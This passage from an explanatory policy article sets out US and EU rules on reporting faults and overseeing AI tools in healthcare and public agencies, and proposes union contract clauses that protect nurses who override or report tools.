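| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-device reporting | Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals have duties too (Babic and colleagues). | Tools that aren't medical devices, and scores that are wrong across a group without a dangerous malfunction |
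| Reports of lost or stolen drugs | Hospitals must report the loss (CBS News). | The software that failed to detect it |
| White House budget office memorandum on "high-impact" AI, 2025 | Federal agencies must test and monitor such tools, train and oversee users, and take their feedback into account (VA OIG). | Counties, private hospitals and any tool that an agency doesn't classify as high-impact |

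The classification in the last row can determine which duties apply. The VA treated a program that drafts notes from patients' visits as high-impact, but not its general chat tools, although staff used those to draft notes too. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

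Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gives clinicians an incentive, but no duty, to add a field for AI-related events to their safety-report system. Adding the field is one of the improvement activities they can choose in 2026, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. The field has to cover near misses as well as harm, and "AI" includes any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. That would include the simple sepsis and drug alerts that staff might not think of as AI.

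State laws on retaliation and safety reporting differ, so an agency should take local legal advice before it promises staff any protection.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with oversight more directly. It classes some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, eligibility for public benefits and some assessments of offenders. The list doesn't name child-protection hotlines, so a tool like the AFST would be covered only if it fell under a broader category.

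Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 applies to "deployers", the organisations that use the systems. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appeared to pose a risk, and report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. The EU has postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

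Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Hundreds of slightly wrong scores might not qualify unless someone could link them to one of these outcomes. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its rules. A nurse who reports an inaccurate alert may not be reporting a breach, since a lawful system can still make mistakes.

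Article 14 gives staff the technical means to override an output, but it doesn't forbid an employer from disciplining someone for an override. Oversight also doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. Ratwani described a simulation in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, and 75 percent of the doctors missed an error in the draft.

### What a contract can add

A union contract can protect the person who overrides a tool more directly than a design rule can. Nurses have begun to raise AI in labour disputes. During a strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital in the winter of 2025–26, some carried signs such as "Ask for a real nurse", Tech Policy Press reports. A clause on overrides might read:

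> The employer will not discipline an employee or lower their performance rating for overriding a tool in good faith or reporting a suspected fault. The employee will record the reason for the override. The employer will answer each report in writing within ten working days and send the union a copy.

The contract should specify who decides whether an override was in good faith, preferably using the definitions in the employer's just-culture policy. It should also cover the opposite case, in which a nurse follows a wrong alert. If the contract protects only overrides, she may face blame for trusting a tool that her employer told her to use.

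Ratwani says that contracts for electronic health record software typically leave the hospital with the liability, and he sees the same thing happening with AI. A hospital's contract could instead require the software company to investigate reported faults, keep the logs and warn its other customers.

A union contract doesn't protect staff outside the bargaining unit, who often include supervisors and agency nurses. An employer can give them the same protection in its own policy, but it can usually withdraw that policy without anyone's agreement.
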